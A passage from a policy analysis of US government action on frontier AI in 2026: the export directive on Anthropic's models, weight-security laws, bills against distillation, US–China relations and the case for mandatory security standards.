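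One official, however, told Politico that the controls on Anthropic were a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

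On 26 June a second letter allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

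Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to do this. It had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would hardly be needed to give the department power over remote access if it already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. One theory he raised is that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make something on the control list. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter mentioned neither individual answers nor any such item. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the directive within three weeks, so the courts may never settle the question.

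The directive shows that the US government can cut off foreign use of a model within hours. Such a cutoff would hamper distillation, at least by people who don't use false American identities, but the directive did not make the weights harder to copy. If it had lasted, it would have made a stolen copy more valuable, as other restrictions on access do. It would also have shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the models, including any who worked on protecting them.

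The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that before the government restricts a closed American model, it should have to show that open or foreign models can't already do the same thing. Otherwise the restriction would only push users towards models that no American authority can monitor or repair.

### What companies have to do

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June sets up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order deals more with what users can do with a model than with how well the laboratory guards it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they don't follow the process. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, questions how voluntary the process is after what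 happened to Anthropic.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Good internal controls would include protection for weights, but a company that neglected them would not be breaking the law. The closest thing to a federal requirement is a section of the defence act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to draw up security rules for companies that supply it with AI.

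California's SB 53 goes a little further. It requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights, though they can choose the measures themselves. They must also report a theft of weights to the state, but only if it results in death or injury, so a laboratory that discovered an intelligence service had secretly copied its weights could lawfully say nothing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lohn describes the security requirements in both laws as generic and abstract.

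Intelligence agencies can help by telling laboratories who is attacking them and how. The National Security Agency has two centres that exchange such information with companies, and the September advisory on distillation made some of what the government knows public. Outsiders cannot tell how many classified warnings the laboratories get. Lohn adds that CISA, the civilian agency that would do much of this work, has lost staff to layoffs. The Straits Times reported that by April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun sharing information with one another about distillation attempts.

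On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for a description of their defences. According to Alper's report for Reuters, he warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no answer from any of them has been made public.

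They could ignore a letter from a member of the minority. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. If the select committee continues in January, Khanna would be well placed to chair it and subpoena the same data. Full answers would be the best evidence so far on how often states try to steal weights, though the committee might have to keep those answers secret.

### Action against distillation

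The White House memo of April raised the possibility of sanctions against foreign distillers, but by early December no sanction specifically for distillation was on the public record. The bill that has advanced furthest, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract capabilities from American models. The government would then consider putting them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, or cutting them off from the American financial system. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to SC Media. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

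Critics of the bill worry about its definitions. Improper extraction would depend largely on whether someone had broken a company's terms of service, which the company writes and can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a proposal to limit the bill to cases that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. The critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names. That seems reasonable, since most of the evidence so far comes from the accusers' own logs.

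| Bill | What it would do | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Name distillers and consider sanctions | Approved by a House committee |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have the standards agency NIST write voluntary standards against distillation | Sent to a House committee in October |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote use of them | Due to go into the annual defence bill |
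| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips | Due to go into the annual defence bill |
| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking machines | Due to go into the annual defence bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Expand incident reporting and audit AI that helps to build AI | Under revision by its Democratic sponsor |

The three chip bills have the best chance of becoming law soon. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that the leaders of both houses and the last committee chairman had agreed to add them to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. It mentions no distillation measure among the additions. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting large clusters of advanced chips abroad. Limits on access to chips make a stolen model less useful, but they don't prevent the theft.

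The administration's policy has been inconsistent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each chip were equal to an H100, the sales would have increased China's stock of about two million by more than 40%. Alibaba was to receive 75,000 of the approved chips, and four months later three American agencies accused it of distillation. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped the sales.

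Z.ai's record suggests that the Entity List would do little against distillation. The company has been on the list since January 2025, but in 2026 it still released the open-weight model that was best at hacking. American agencies say it also kept collecting answers from Claude and GPT. A listing makes American chips and software harder to buy, but it is unlikely to stop a developer that already breaks the seller's rules by renting accounts under false names.

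In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China made 12 recommendations in a joint report. Most concern Americans using Chinese models rather than Chinese companies taking American ones. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak. A federal order made public in October already bans DeepSeek from civilian agencies. One group of recommendations covers sharing threat information, and another, about a page long, covers deterring illicit extraction.

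The committees also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to frontier models for training, as quoted in Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) likes this idea best but finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, so he expects companies to keep choosing Chinese ones until there is a good domestic alternative. The programme would win back customers, but it would also give China some of what the United States accuses it of taking, because lawful access for training would mean authorised distillation and anyone in China could download the resulting models.

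### China's response and its own controls

China's embassy called the American accusations of distillation "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. Beijing responds to espionage charges by denying that the state steals trade secrets, and it usually adds that it will take whatever measures are necessary to protect Chinese firms. After the 2014 charges against its officers, Beijing suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity. It also condemned Washington's sanctions on five firms tied to Ding.

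China's threat of countermeasures is credible. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on the Entity List. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, which American factories need. Both sides suspended their measures after the two presidents met. S&P Global reported in July that the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Fear of breaking the truce is a likely reason. On 23 November the department ended the gap by adding seven Southeast Asian companies in a case about chips. Listing DeepSeek or Moonshot AI over distillation would carry a much higher risk of retaliation.

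China also restricts what leaves the country. Since 2020 its list of controlled exports has included some AI technologies, such as the algorithms that recommend videos. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese engineers had moved to Singapore, complied with these rules. The authorities restrict staff through the travel warnings and surrendered passports described earlier. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that such limits would deprive some countries of the Chinese open models they see as insurance against an American cut-off.

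In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Lohn remembers the optimism of that time and hears much less of it today. The agreement would also be poorly suited to protecting model weights. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system is useful to an intelligence service, so either government could call stealing it ordinary spying for national security, which the agreement did not rule out.

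In September 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. It is unclear whether theft is on the agenda, though American officials raised distillation at the July meeting in Chengdu. A general promise not to steal weights would be almost impossible to check. It might be easier to agree to warn each other if a criminal group obtained a dangerous model, because neither government would gain from that. But the government giving the warning would have to admit that one of its own companies had lost control of its model.

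### Should security standards be mandatory?

The economic case for a mandatory standard is that a laboratory bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose that a security programme costs $k$ a year and lowers the yearly probability of a theft by $r$. If a theft would cost the company $l$ and everyone else $e$, the company gains from the programme when $rl > k$, but the country gains when

$$r(l + e) > k.$$

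In an invented example, a security programme costs $1 billion and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion, so the programme saves the company an average of $0.5 billion a year and the country as a whole, including the company, $2.5 billion. A company that considered only its own losses would not pay for it. The loss to everyone else ($e$) is probably large for a model that could help to attack hospitals or power grids.

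Lohn wants a federal standard more specific than the state laws, applied only to companies that spend or earn enough to afford it. If Congress won't pass one, he suggests copying the cybersecurity directives that the Transportation Security Administration has imposed on pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. CISA might be able to impose similar directives on AI companies, or at least make them report breaches. He also thinks Congress should demand proof that a laboratory can protect its technology before helping it with energy, finance or relief from regulation.

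Opponents can point out that nobody knows what the standard should require, since RAND's experts disagreed even about limits on outgoing data. A rule at RAND's third security level would cost money without stopping a leading state, and the fifth may not be achievable yet. Rules also go out of date quickly when AI systems get better at hacking every few months. The AI Cyber Defense Act would give NIST 180 days to start talking to companies but sets no deadline for writing the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

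A common standard would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones, so any slowdown it caused would reduce the United States' lead. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Another concern is how the government would use such powers, because in June it forced a model offline over a flaw that may have been trivial. War on the Rocks published a proposal for a security review agency with its own legal powers for emergencies and safeguards against industry influence. Anthropic also wants a legal process for blocking unsafe releases, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These proposals mainly concern model releases, but an agency that inspected security would need the same limits.

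The strongest case is for a duty to report any theft or attempted theft of weights to the federal government, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would cost little and slow no research. The government could also infer more from an absence of reports. In the earlier example, where a laboratory had an even chance of noticing a theft, the absence of reports lowered the estimated probability of a theft only from 20% to about 16%. If companies always reported what they noticed, the estimate would fall to about 11%.

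The first version of the pipeline rules, written after a ransomware attack in 2021, prescribed detailed measures, and operators complained that many didn't suit their equipment. A year later the agency required results instead and let companies choose how to achieve them. A similar rule for AI could require a laboratory to keep its weights out of reach of an expert team that attacks its systems every year. This would avoid the dispute over particular measures, although no test team can fully imitate a state that also bribes staff and tampers with suppliers.

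The new Congress will be more interested in such rules than the old one. Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. But President Trump has repeatedly played down calls for regulation and could veto the bill. Based on the seat counts of 1 December, overriding a veto would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every member voted and all Democrats supported the override.
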